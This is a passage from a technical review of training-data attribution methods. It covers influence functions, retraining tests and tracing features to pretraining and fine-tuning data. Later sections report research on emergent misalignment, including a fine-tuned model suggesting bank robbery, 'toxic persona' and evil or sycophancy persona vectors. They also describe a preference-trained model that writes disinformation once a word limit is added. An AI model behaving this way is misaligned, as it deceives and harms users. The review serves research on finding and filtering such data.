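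EK-FAC treats each layer separately. At each token, the gradient for a layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If these vectors vary independently, two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices are enough to describe the layer's curvature, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. Inverting these two matrices gives the inverse of the layer's much larger curvature matrix. The vectors often don't vary independently, so EK-FAC takes only the directions from the two matrices and estimates the curvature along each direction from real gradients. Researchers also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous influences.

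Gradients for every training document also take a lot of computation and storage. The corpus that Chang and colleagues searched has 365 million texts, and each full gradient would have close to 8 billion numbers. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, so they could store the gradients and reuse them for every query. They also scaled every compressed gradient to length 1, because texts with unusually large gradients would otherwise rank near the top for every query. The resulting score can rank texts but no longer estimates the size of an effect.

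Such details can decide whether a method works at all. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had done well at picking out the relevant sentences from about 300 distractors. When Chang and colleagues replicated that test, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.40. This score is 1 if a relevant sentence always comes first and 0.5 if one always comes second. The score fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences, and the sentences TRAK ranked highest made the correct answer less likely on average. Chang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the lack of scaling and to the way TRAK computes and corrects its gradients.

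### From a prediction to a feature

Nothing in the derivation requires φ to be a loss. It can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, including the activation of a feature. If v is the feature's direction and a(x) is the activation vector at some layer on a text x, one can use

φ = average of v · a(x) over a set of probe texts.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take this approach, with v either a probe direction or an SAE latent. The document's own term in the formula, ∇L(z), stays the same, because the next-token loss is still what trains the model:

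I(z) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The version printed in the paper omits the minus sign. Using it with an ordinary loss gradient would rank the documents in reverse, with those that suppress the feature at the top.

Using v · a(x) also avoids a problem with the latent's own activation, which a ReLU sets to exactly zero wherever the latent is inactive. The slope there is also zero, so no document would seem to have any influence. The choice of probe texts still matters because the same direction can depend on different weights in different contexts.

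Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a similar formula but restrict it to the weights of one unit:

I(z) = −∇ᵤL(z)ᵀ Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇ᵤφ,

where u marks the weights that belong to the unit. For an attention head, these are the matrices that determine where the head attends and what it copies, and φ measures how well the head does its job on artificial sequences. The restriction makes the calculation much cheaper. Tracing took about 12 hours of GPU time for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and 384 hours for OLMo-2-7B, which is 500 times larger. It wasn't feasible to score the whole pretraining corpus, so in the Pythia models the researchers scored around a million training sequences from the period in which the head formed.

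The restriction leaves out indirect effects. Suppose a unit's activation is the product of two weights, w₁ = 2 in an earlier layer and w₂ = 3 in the unit itself. Giving a document slightly more weight raises w₁ by 0.1 and lowers w₂ by 0.1. The change in w₁ adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the activation, and the change in w₂ subtracts 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the activation rises by about 0.1. The restricted formula includes only the change in w₂, so it predicts a change of −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count only direct effects. They argue that adding up effects along the whole path would be noisy and would mix the unit's own training with that of the units before it.

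The restriction makes sense for a head or a neuron, which has its own weights, but a direction in the residual stream has none, because every earlier layer contributes to it. Chen and colleagues suggest using the weights of the latent's encoder and decoder, but these belong to the dictionary, so the result would show, at best, how documents affect the dictionary. The formula with a direction is therefore the better starting point for tracing a feature to the model's own training data. Practical versions still leave out some of the weights. Kowal and colleagues used only the attention layers in their main results, partly to save memory.

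### Cheaper scores

Successively removing parts of the formula gives several scores that take less compute. Let J_x describe how small changes in the weights change the activation vector on the probe text x, and let J_z do the same for the training text z. Let g be the slope of the training text's loss with respect to its activation vector. The chain rule gives ∇(v · a(x)) = J_xᵀv, and the part of ∇L(z) that can affect the feature is J_zᵀg.

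Kowal and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves

I(z) ≈ −vᵀ (J_x J_zᵀ) g.

This drops the resistance from the rest of the training data. The matrix in brackets describes how a change that training makes on z carries over to x. If the two texts depend on entirely separate weights, it is zero, and training on z can't affect the feature on x. The next step replaces this matrix with the identity as well:

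I(z) ≈ −v · g.

The probe text has now disappeared from the formula, along with any information about whether learning from z would transfer to it.

The slope g still takes a backward pass to compute. Since −g points in the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training text more likely, Kowal and colleagues replace it with a difference between two activations. This gives the projection difference, a score already in use in *Persona Vectors* (2025):

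score = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)],

where the model writes its own response to the same prompt. They justify this replacement by plausibility rather than proof. The vector filter goes one step further and drops the model's response, leaving v · a(training response).

| Score | What it leaves out | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Interactions between layers, because of EK-FAC | 1,170, not counting the Hessian |
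| Projection difference | Curvature, transfer between texts and the true gradient | 142 |
| Vector filter | All of these, and what the model would already write | 57 |

Suppose the model's own response to one prompt has a reading of 3 along v, and the training response has 3.2. For another prompt, the readings are 0.1 and 2. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the model already behaves that way. The projection difference is 0.2 for the first example and 1.9 for the second, so it ranks the second higher, which seems right.

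The vector filter shows only which texts activate the feature, which is the easy question. Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations, but the derivation replaces a matrix with the identity without giving conditions under which the resulting error is small, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores are. In some fine-tuning experiments, they still did about as well as the full formula. Both scores suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, where most documents don't divide into a prompt and a response.

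### Estimating effects without gradients

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) trace predictions to training examples without using gradients over the model's weights. They divide the training data into a few hundred or a thousand overlapping subsets, with each example in several of them. For each subset, they learn a small correction to the frozen model, computed from its activations at one layer and added to its output scores. They train the correction to improve the model's predictions on the subset's examples while leaving its predictions on other examples nearly unchanged. To trace a new prediction, they apply each correction in turn and record how much it lowers the loss.

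They then work out which individual examples could explain the subsets' results. Suppose there are six documents and four subsets, and each document belongs to a different pair of subsets. The loss falls by 0.5 for subsets 1 and 3 and doesn't change for 2 and 4. The simplest explanation is that the document in subsets 1 and 3 has an influence of 0.5 and the others have none. Another explanation also fits exactly: the document in subsets 1 and 2 and the one in 3 and 4 each have an influence of 0.5, and the one in 2 and 4 has −0.5. An L1 penalty, like the one that makes SAEs sparse, selects the first explanation. With 1,000 subsets, the researchers could score about 11.4 million examples.

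The method assumes that a few examples have most of the influence and that the effects of removing examples add up. The second assumption fails even for the three numbers in the earlier example. Removing the 1 raises φ by 2 and removing the 2 raises it by 1, but removing both leaves only the 6 and raises φ by 6, not 3.

Dagli and colleagues say that their corrections are fitted to the responses of retrained models. This claim seems too strong, because the procedure they describe doesn't retrain any models to learn the corrections. The published version also estimates effects on predictions, not on features. Estimating effects on a feature would require modifying the method to correct the activations at the feature's own layer.

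The evaluation of STRIDE also helps in judging other methods. It used 256 subsets of the pretraining data to set targets for how changing the data affects predictions, then correlated each method's estimates with those targets. In models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.16 to 0.18 for STRIDE, 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGRA, a gradient method, and 0.08 to 0.10 for a simple comparison of shared words. Noise in the targets may lower these correlations, because two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the data. Even so, correlations this low are weak support for any claim about a particular document. In fine-tuning, STRIDE's correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.40.

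### Do influence functions work in large networks?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. But large networks have many equally good sets of weights, and training usually stops before reaching any minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian can then have flat or downward-curving directions and the original formula is undefined.

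Stopping training early can cause large errors even when the loss is well behaved. If training on the earlier data 1, 2 and 6 starts at θ = 0 and stops halfway to the mean, it ends at θ = 1.5. Without the 6, it ends at θ = 0.75, so removing the 6 lowers φ from 3 to 1.5. The formula, applied at θ = 1.5, predicts a change of −3, twice the true change.

In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and add damping. Bae, Ng and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the result doesn't really describe retraining. It describes a different change to the model, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the weights θˢ where training stopped, this is the θ that minimises

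average of D(new outputs, old outputs) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² + εL(z, θ).

For a language model, D measures how far the new next-token probabilities on the training data are from the old ones, and λ is the damping. The first two terms keep the finished model's other predictions and its weights close to where they were as the document changes the model. The influence function is a first-order approximation of this response, accurate when ε is small. It doesn't estimate what would have happened if the model had never been trained on the document, which might also have changed everything it learned afterwards.

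In 2023, Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, not against models retrained without the documents. Good agreement shows that EK-FAC approximates that response, but not that removing a document would have the predicted effect. They also warned that their models were smaller than the one behind the assistant whose answers they studied, and that influence patterns changed with model size.

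Later assessments have been mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Kowal and colleagues cite 2024 work by Li and others in which large influence scores could accompany negligible changes in a language model's behaviour, and a 2022 study in which BM25 matched or beat influence methods at finding statements of facts. The BM25 result is weaker evidence against influence functions than it seems, because the texts that state a fact aren't necessarily the ones that influence its prediction.

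### Checking an estimate by retraining

These doubts make it hard to trust an influence score on theoretical grounds alone, but researchers can test it. They remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model over the relevant period, and measure the feature again. They then repeat the test with an equal number of randomly chosen documents removed instead, since a model trained on less data might have a weaker feature anyway. If φ falls from 5 to 4 without the top-ranked documents but only to 4.9 without the random ones, the top-ranked documents contributed more to the feature than random documents did. If φ falls to 4.1 without the random ones, most of the drop comes from having less data.

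Chen and colleagues tested their method this way during pretraining, in models of up to 160 million parameters. To remove a document, they blocked its gradient and left the rest of the training sequence unchanged. They also repeated high-influence documents to see whether the attention head formed sooner, and again compared the result with random documents. Their main retraining experiments involved attention heads, not SAE latents.

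Random removal is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Most documents have nothing to do with a given feature, so a plain search for texts that activate it might beat random removal too. An influence function is worth the extra computation only if removing its top documents changes the feature more than removing the same number chosen by activation or by BM25. Repeating each run with several seeds also helps, because changing the seed alone may alter the feature at least as much as changing which documents are removed.

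Retraining tests are also more informative about groups of documents than about single ones. Removing one document among millions usually changes the feature by less than the random variation between training runs, so researchers remove thousands at once. Because the effects of individual documents aren't additive, a successful group test doesn't show how much each document contributed, or whether any one of them mattered by itself.

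## Which pretraining documents shape a given feature?

In published work, no one appears to have retrained a language model to test whether particular pretraining documents produced an SAE feature. The closest experiment is on attention heads: Chen and colleagues used their influence formula for single units to find the training text that influenced two kinds of head, then retrained small models with that text removed or repeated.

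### What an induction head does

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information from those with large weights. An induction head continues repeated text. If the tokens A B occurred earlier and A has just occurred again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

Suppose a news story mentions "Marta Kowalska", each name is one token, and "Marta" appears again later. Two heads produce the repetition:

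1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Kowalska", it adds the information that the preceding token was "Marta".
2. In a later layer, at the second "Marta", the induction head attends to the position that carries this information. It finds "Kowalska" there and raises that token's score.

To measure how well a head does this, Chen and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens followed by an exact copy. The head's score is the average attention weight from each token in the copy to the token that followed it in the original sequence. Because the sequences are random, the model can't rely on memorised phrases. In the Pythia models, an induction head's score stays near 0.1 early in training and then climbs steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5, so it is easy to see when the head forms.

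### Deleting and repeating the training text

The researchers trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch, keeping the official settings, data order and random seeds but saving many more checkpoints. They then scored every training sequence in a window around the time the heads formed. For the smallest model's induction head, the window ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999 and contained 1,024,000 sequences of about 2,000 tokens each. A sequence can hold several short documents, so the method traces a head to stretches of text rather than to individual documents.

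The researchers retrained each model, either deleting the highest-scoring sequences by blocking their gradients or repeating those sequences. For induction heads, the deleted sequences made up just under 10% of the window in every model. In the smallest model, they made up less than 0.1% of the whole training run.

Deleting these sequences delayed or weakened both induction heads and previous-token heads at all four sizes, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random sequences had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the sequences selected by score, at least as a group, matter for the heads.

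Random sequences are an easy baseline to beat, so Chen and colleagues also inserted sequences that matched the high-scoring ones in repeated two- and three-token phrases, source and entropy (how varied the tokens are). The high-scoring sequences still had the strongest effect. The ranking barely changed when they recomputed it with other random seeds, though this doesn't show that the effects of retraining are equally stable.

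The same interventions changed how well the models used context in general. The researchers measured this as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50. Suppressing induction heads worsened this score, and encouraging them improved it. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but they accept that confounders remain possible, since repetitive text could improve the heads and in-context learning separately.

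### What the influential text looked like

Much of the highest-scoring text was repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, program code, database records and a page containing only "Aczg" repeated. Text that a data-cleaning filter might discard was therefore among the most useful for forming this mechanism. In two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and 7B, the top sequences contained looser repetition, such as lists of months with a number beside each. The researchers didn't retrain those models, so nobody has tested whether that text had any effect.

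Influence was uneven but spread across many sequences. Among sequences with positive scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total, so the average sequence in that group was up to about nine times as influential as the average one in the rest.

To test whether the repetitive structure was what mattered, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 top sequences and write programs that generated new text from them. Inserting this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10–16% in all four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. The documents' original meaning was therefore mostly unnecessary. But variety seems to have helped, since in the smallest model synthetic text worked better than real high-scoring text up to 50,000 sequences, while real text worked better at 100,000.

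### When the heads formed, and whether they did

The models trained without the influential text eventually reached induction scores similar to those of the models that saw it twice. The text therefore affected when the induction heads formed more than whether they formed. In their summary for non-specialists, Chen and colleagues also say that they controlled how fast the circuits emerged.

Influential sequences were also spread evenly through the window, with no burst just before the score rose sharply. When the researchers replaced those from steps 1,400–1,500 with influential sequences from earlier or later, the replacements still worked better than random text. The head even continued to develop when they blocked the gradients from a random 95% of sequences. They conclude that the head forms through steady accumulation.

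To see how this could work, suppose the average sequence supplies a signal of 1 towards the head, which needs 600 steps at that rate, and the top 10% of sequences supply half the total signal. Suppose also that the speed depends on the average signal in the text the model still learns from, not on the amount of text.

| Text the model learns from | Average signal | Steps until the head forms |
|---|---|---|
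| All of it | 1 | 600 |
| All but a random 10% | 1 | 600 |
| A random 5% | 1, with more noise | 600 or more |
| All but the top 10% | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 1,080 |
| All of it, with the top 10% repeated | 1.5 / 1.1 = 1.36 | 440 |
| Only text that supplies no signal | 0 | Never |

This account makes the 95% result less surprising, because the researchers blocked sequences at random. The remaining text had the same mixture as before and included about one in twenty of the influential sequences. The result shows that the head can develop from much less text, but doesn't test whether it needs repetition.

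Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came close to testing the last row of the table. They estimated how giving each token more weight in training would affect each attention head in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. One of the main patterns in these estimates picked out tokens that continued a repeated sequence, such as the later occurrences of a rare biological term. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models from scratch at each setting. Multiplying by 2 or 4 made induction heads form sooner, while multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented them from forming.

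The two studies are compatible because the data must contain repetition, but plenty of text other than a given document can supply it. The interventions also differed in length. Chen and colleagues changed the data only within their window, so later training could make up for what was missing, while Wang and Murfet reduced the weight of the repeated tokens throughout training.

Data can also determine which of two mechanisms a model learns. In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small models to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right by counting brackets instead of checking the nesting. On the strings left out, 100 models had an average accuracy of 0.31, which means that most had learned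 to count. After the researchers added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.004. Adding a different kind of string raised it to 0.50. Both kinds of string are consistent with both rules, so checking which rule they fit would not have predicted their effect.

It is unclear which of these cases a typical feature resembles. Almost any long text teaches a model something about repetition, whereas Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the one-layer model's training data. At that rate, Arabic script would fill about 1,300 of the sequences in a window of a million. Deleting 100,000 sequences could remove all of them and might prevent an Arabic script feature from forming, but that result would be trivial. It would be more interesting to learn whether some of the 1,300 matter much more than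 the rest, or whether text in another language matters too.

### What the evidence shows about SAE features

Chen and colleagues also applied their method to two SAE latents in Pythia-70M. The top-ranked text was full of LaTeX notation for one latent and line breaks for the other. They show only these top-ranked examples and did no retraining. Searching for text that strongly activates each latent might have found the same passages, and if they used the SAE's weights, the ranking doesn't concern Pythia.

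Even for attention heads, it was sometimes hard to say which unit to trace. Text chosen for one induction head in the 14-million-parameter model also affected the other induction heads, but had much less influence on heads with other functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one lost 0.26 of its induction score. Measuring only that head could have suggested that the model was losing the ability, when other heads were taking over induction. Latents that split or absorb one another could mislead in the same way, so a test should measure groups of related latents as well as single ones.

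A small exploratory project examined 20 SAE latents from a dictionary of about 16,000 for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The author spent about 20 hours on it as part of an application to a research programme. For each latent, the author ranked 10,000 documents from The Pile once by estimated influence and once by activation, then compared the top 200 from each ranking. The overlap, defined as the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.468, or about 128 shared documents out of 200. Two random lists of 200 would share about four, an overlap of 0.01.

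The method made much of this overlap likely in advance, so it is limited evidence that the documents that activate a latent also shape it. The author measured influence on the latent's activation in its max-activating documents, so the texts that defined one list also helped to determine the other. According to the project's notes, the sum of the squared activations was used in place of the dictionary's real training loss. For a latent with activation f on an input x, the gradient of f² with respect to the encoder direction is 2fx. This gradient is zero when the latent is inactive and tends to grow with the activation, so documents that activate the latent strongly would tend to rank highly regardless of what happened in training.

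The second part of the project was about why one latent splits into two. For 50 pairs of latents, the author estimated which of 1,000 documents would make their decoder directions more alike. The hypothesis was that both latents would fire on the same tokens in these documents. A few examples seemed to fit, but the results across all 50 pairs didn't support it.

The project also couldn't have shown which documents shaped Gemma. It computed gradients only for the dictionary's weights and kept Gemma's fixed, so it could only have shown how a document would affect the dictionary. It is unknown whether the dictionary was trained on these documents. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of this size on 4 billion tokens from the same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1, an earlier model. That text may include some of The Pile, but outsiders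 can't check because Google hasn't published it.

### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing test would combine the retraining done for attention heads with features that have already proved stable. It needs a small open model with a known data order, such as Pythia-160M, and could go as follows:

1. Choose about ten latents that recur in several dictionaries and form after a known checkpoint. Fix these latents, and the texts for measuring them, before any retraining. Otherwise, one could always find some latent afterwards that had changed in the expected way.
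2. Rank the training sequences by their influence on each latent's direction, using the model's weights and not the dictionary's.
3. For each latent, delete the top sequences in one set of runs. In other runs, delete the same number at random, and the same number matched for source, length and how strongly they activate the latent.
4. Repeat every run with several seeds, and use the same seeds for each kind of deletion.
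5. Train one crosscoder on all of the resulting models, so that a rotated direction doesn't look like a missing feature. Where labels exist, check the result with a probe.
6. Continue training long after the deletions end, and also run versions in which the deletions never end. This would separate a delay from a permanent loss.

The matched sequences in the third step are the most important control, but the ten latents are also controls for one another. Deleting the text behind an Arabic latent should weaken that latent but not one for DNA sequences, and vice versa. If both weaken, the deletion has probably just made the model worse overall.

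Researchers can now make the comparison exact for one run, but they still need several seeds. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) trained pairs of models whose training data differed only in one 194-token passage, inserted at step 200 of 9,536. The two models' weights were identical until then and training was deterministic afterwards, so the insertion caused every later difference between them. But any other passage might also have changed training slightly, so only a comparison with other passages and seeds can show that the content was responsible.

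The number of seeds needed depends on how much the feature's strength varies between them. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 and deleting the influential text lowers the strength by 0.3. With two independent runs for each kind of deletion, the standard error of the difference is also 0.3, so the effect would be indistinguishable from noise. Eight runs of each kind reduce the standard error to 0.15. Using the same seeds for each kind of deletion reduces the standard error further if the paired runs stay similar.

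The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Deleting by influence weakens the latent more than deleting matched text | Influence identifies text that a search by activation misses |
| Both deletions weaken it equally, and more than random deletion | Text about the concept matters, but estimating influence adds nothing |
| The latent forms later but becomes just as strong | The text affected the timing |
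| No deletion does more than a random one | The text is replaceable, or the estimates are poor |

The last result would be the hardest to interpret. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing influence estimates with the results of retraining small models, to tell whether a failure comes from the estimate or from the hypothesis about the data. The estimates could also fail to predict the effect of removing a document because they describe the effect of slightly changing its weight.

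Deleting whole sequences may also be too crude. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a Pythia-160M model. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably harmed the model's predictions. Suppressing about 2% of tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. A document can contain a few influential tokens among thousands of irrelevant ones, so the feature experiment would be worth repeating with tokens in place of sequences.

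An intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Wang and Murfet chose their second kind of bracket string to make counting a less favourable solution. The strings instead made correct nesting more favourable, which also shifted the models in the intended direction. Similarly, if deleting a set of documents weakened a feature, researchers would still have to find out what in those documents mattered, perhaps by writing synthetic text as Chen and colleagues did.

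The main obstacle is compute. With ten latents, two kinds of latent-specific deletion and eight seeds, the experiment needs 160 retrained models, plus the random controls and the versions with permanent deletions. Fine-tuning takes far less compute to repeat, and the closest work on SAE features has used it. For example, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) relates changes in individual latents to about 200 fine-tuning examples.

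## Can fine-tuning examples be traced through features?

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to score every example, remove the suspicious ones and train again. The datasets in this section range from 200 to 378,000 examples. Retraining also takes relatively little compute, especially with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Because every run starts from the same finished model, a direction found before fine-tuning is more likely to keep its meaning afterwards than one found early in pretraining.

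A feature that matters after fine-tuning may have formed during pretraining, with the fine-tuning examples only making the model use it more. Tracing the feature to those examples would then show what increased its use, but not where the model learned it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a hard test for attribution because the training examples don't resemble the behaviour they cause.

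Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct and incorrect answers to them. Models fine-tuned on the incorrect answers became misaligned, while those fine-tuned on the correct ones did not. For example, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Since both groups of models were trained on the same questions, the difference between them is good causal evidence that the incorrect answers, as a group, caused the misalignment.

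To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining data. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning as follows:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and recorded each latent's average activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and chose 1,000 candidates.
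3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, and read the texts that activated the ten latents most strongly.

The latent with the strongest control over misalignment appeared to represent a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression result is more convincing, because the team had selected the ten latents for their ability to make the original model misaligned. The toxic persona latent was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its average activation was enough to tell the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

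Other results suggest that GPT-4o and similar models already had something like this persona. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also made a reasoning model misaligned, although a reward contains far less information than a written answer. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, training on 200 benign examples suppressed it completely.

The SAE was trained on pretraining data and kept fixed, so it was poorly suited to finding a feature that fine-tuning had created. The study connects misalignment to a latent and to whole datasets, but it doesn't identify which of the 6,000 examples contributed most.

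Researchers can sometimes see what fine-tuning has done without a dictionary of features. Minder and colleagues (2025) took models fine-tuned on a narrow subject and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. This method can reveal the subject of a secret dataset, but not the effect of any one example in it. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace from the activations, so the method may work much worse on models trained on a broad mixture.

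### Predicting which examples will shift a trait

*Persona Vectors*, the 2025 Anthropic paper that introduced the projection difference, starts from a trait chosen in advance, such as evil or sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It uses the description to collect two contrasting groups of activations and takes the difference between their averages as the persona vector, without using a dictionary.

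The projection difference compares each training response with the model's own response along this vector. Computing it requires no fine-tuning, so developers can screen the data before fine-tuning begins. It can catch examples that an ordinary content filter misses. Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Kowal and colleagues compared the projection difference and the simpler vector filter with two gradient methods, ordinary influence functions and their own Concept Influence. Concept Influence traces the activation of a direction instead of the loss on a response. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. In one maths problem, Natalia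 sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The benign answer gives the total as 72, while the bad one doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets 144.

For the gradient methods, they used the fine-tuned model's most evil or sycophantic responses as probe texts. They ranked the training examples by each method, removed examples from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. An LLM judge then scored how strongly the retrained model's answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

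Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training only on the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on a subset chosen by influence.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and for both traits, and took about as long to compute. The vector filter was about 20 times faster and often did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the maths mistakes, it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference became less reliable than the gradient methods. This makes sense because a wrong answer of 144 clips doesn't sound evil, so there's no obvious reason it would activate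 an evil direction.

The cheap methods looked better on a real dataset. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers, and used each method to select the safest examples:

| Training data | Evil score | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the English conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
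| The safest 5%, chosen by the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter gave the best balance of safety and ability overall. But the full dataset raised the evil score by only 1.8 points out of 100, and training on any 5% of the data might have raised it less. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the score's drop from 2.3 to 0.8.

### A harmful behaviour in preference training

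The researchers had planted the bad examples in all of these experiments except the last. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a problem that had arisen by itself in OLMo 2 7B. The model was first fine-tuned on example responses, and then on about 378,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes accepted responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

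After the first stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After the second, it still refused the plain request but often complied when it included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

To trace this change, the researchers generated 150 prompts on which the earlier model refused and the later one complied. They ran the earlier model over both responses to each prompt, subtracted the average activations, and averaged the results into a single direction:

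behaviour = average of [a(later model's response) − a(earlier model's response)].

They did the same for every preference pair,

pair = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response),

and ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity to the behaviour direction. A high score means that the pair rewards the kind of change that took place. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or offensive request and the rejected one refused.

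The direction is a probe, not a latent from a dictionary. The researchers then changed the preference data in three ways and repeated the second stage:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Removing data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

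The first result is strong evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour, since removing 8% of the data eliminated more than half of the behaviour. The removal also didn't worsen mathematics performance, instruction following or excessive refusal. When 30,000 pairs were removed, the probe did better than both an LLM judge and a gradient method, although both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals tested.

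Swapping the labels both removes a push towards compliance and adds a push towards refusal, so the larger reduction doesn't mean that the original pairs caused 78% of the problem.

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $30, compared with 128 hours and $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the LLM judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 candidates from each version of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction, and used GPT-5-mini to score all 3.2 million responses. The tenfold saving over the gradient method therefore applies only to someone who already has the probe or can build it from far fewer responses.

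### Why filtering often fails

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reported much less encouraging results from a model in the next OLMo generation. They first checked their methods on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 benign ones. Each method removed 6,000 examples before retraining:

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
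|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the activation method, yet its model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Either some risky examples matter much more than others, or the results vary a lot between training runs. Influence functions worked barely better than random removal here, which is hard to reconcile with how well they worked for Kowal and colleagues.

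The main experiment tested seven ordinary behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and saying "your feelings are valid". The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest for a behaviour, and retrained. For most behaviours, no method did better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples used "valid" together with words like "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from saying "your feelings are valid".

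Refusal was the exception, because filtering reduced it and training only on coding problems didn't produce it at all. Adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought it back. This is better evidence than removal alone, because it shows that the examples can produce the behaviour as well as sustain it. The result also fits the OLMo 2 study, where the behaviour was a failure to refuse.

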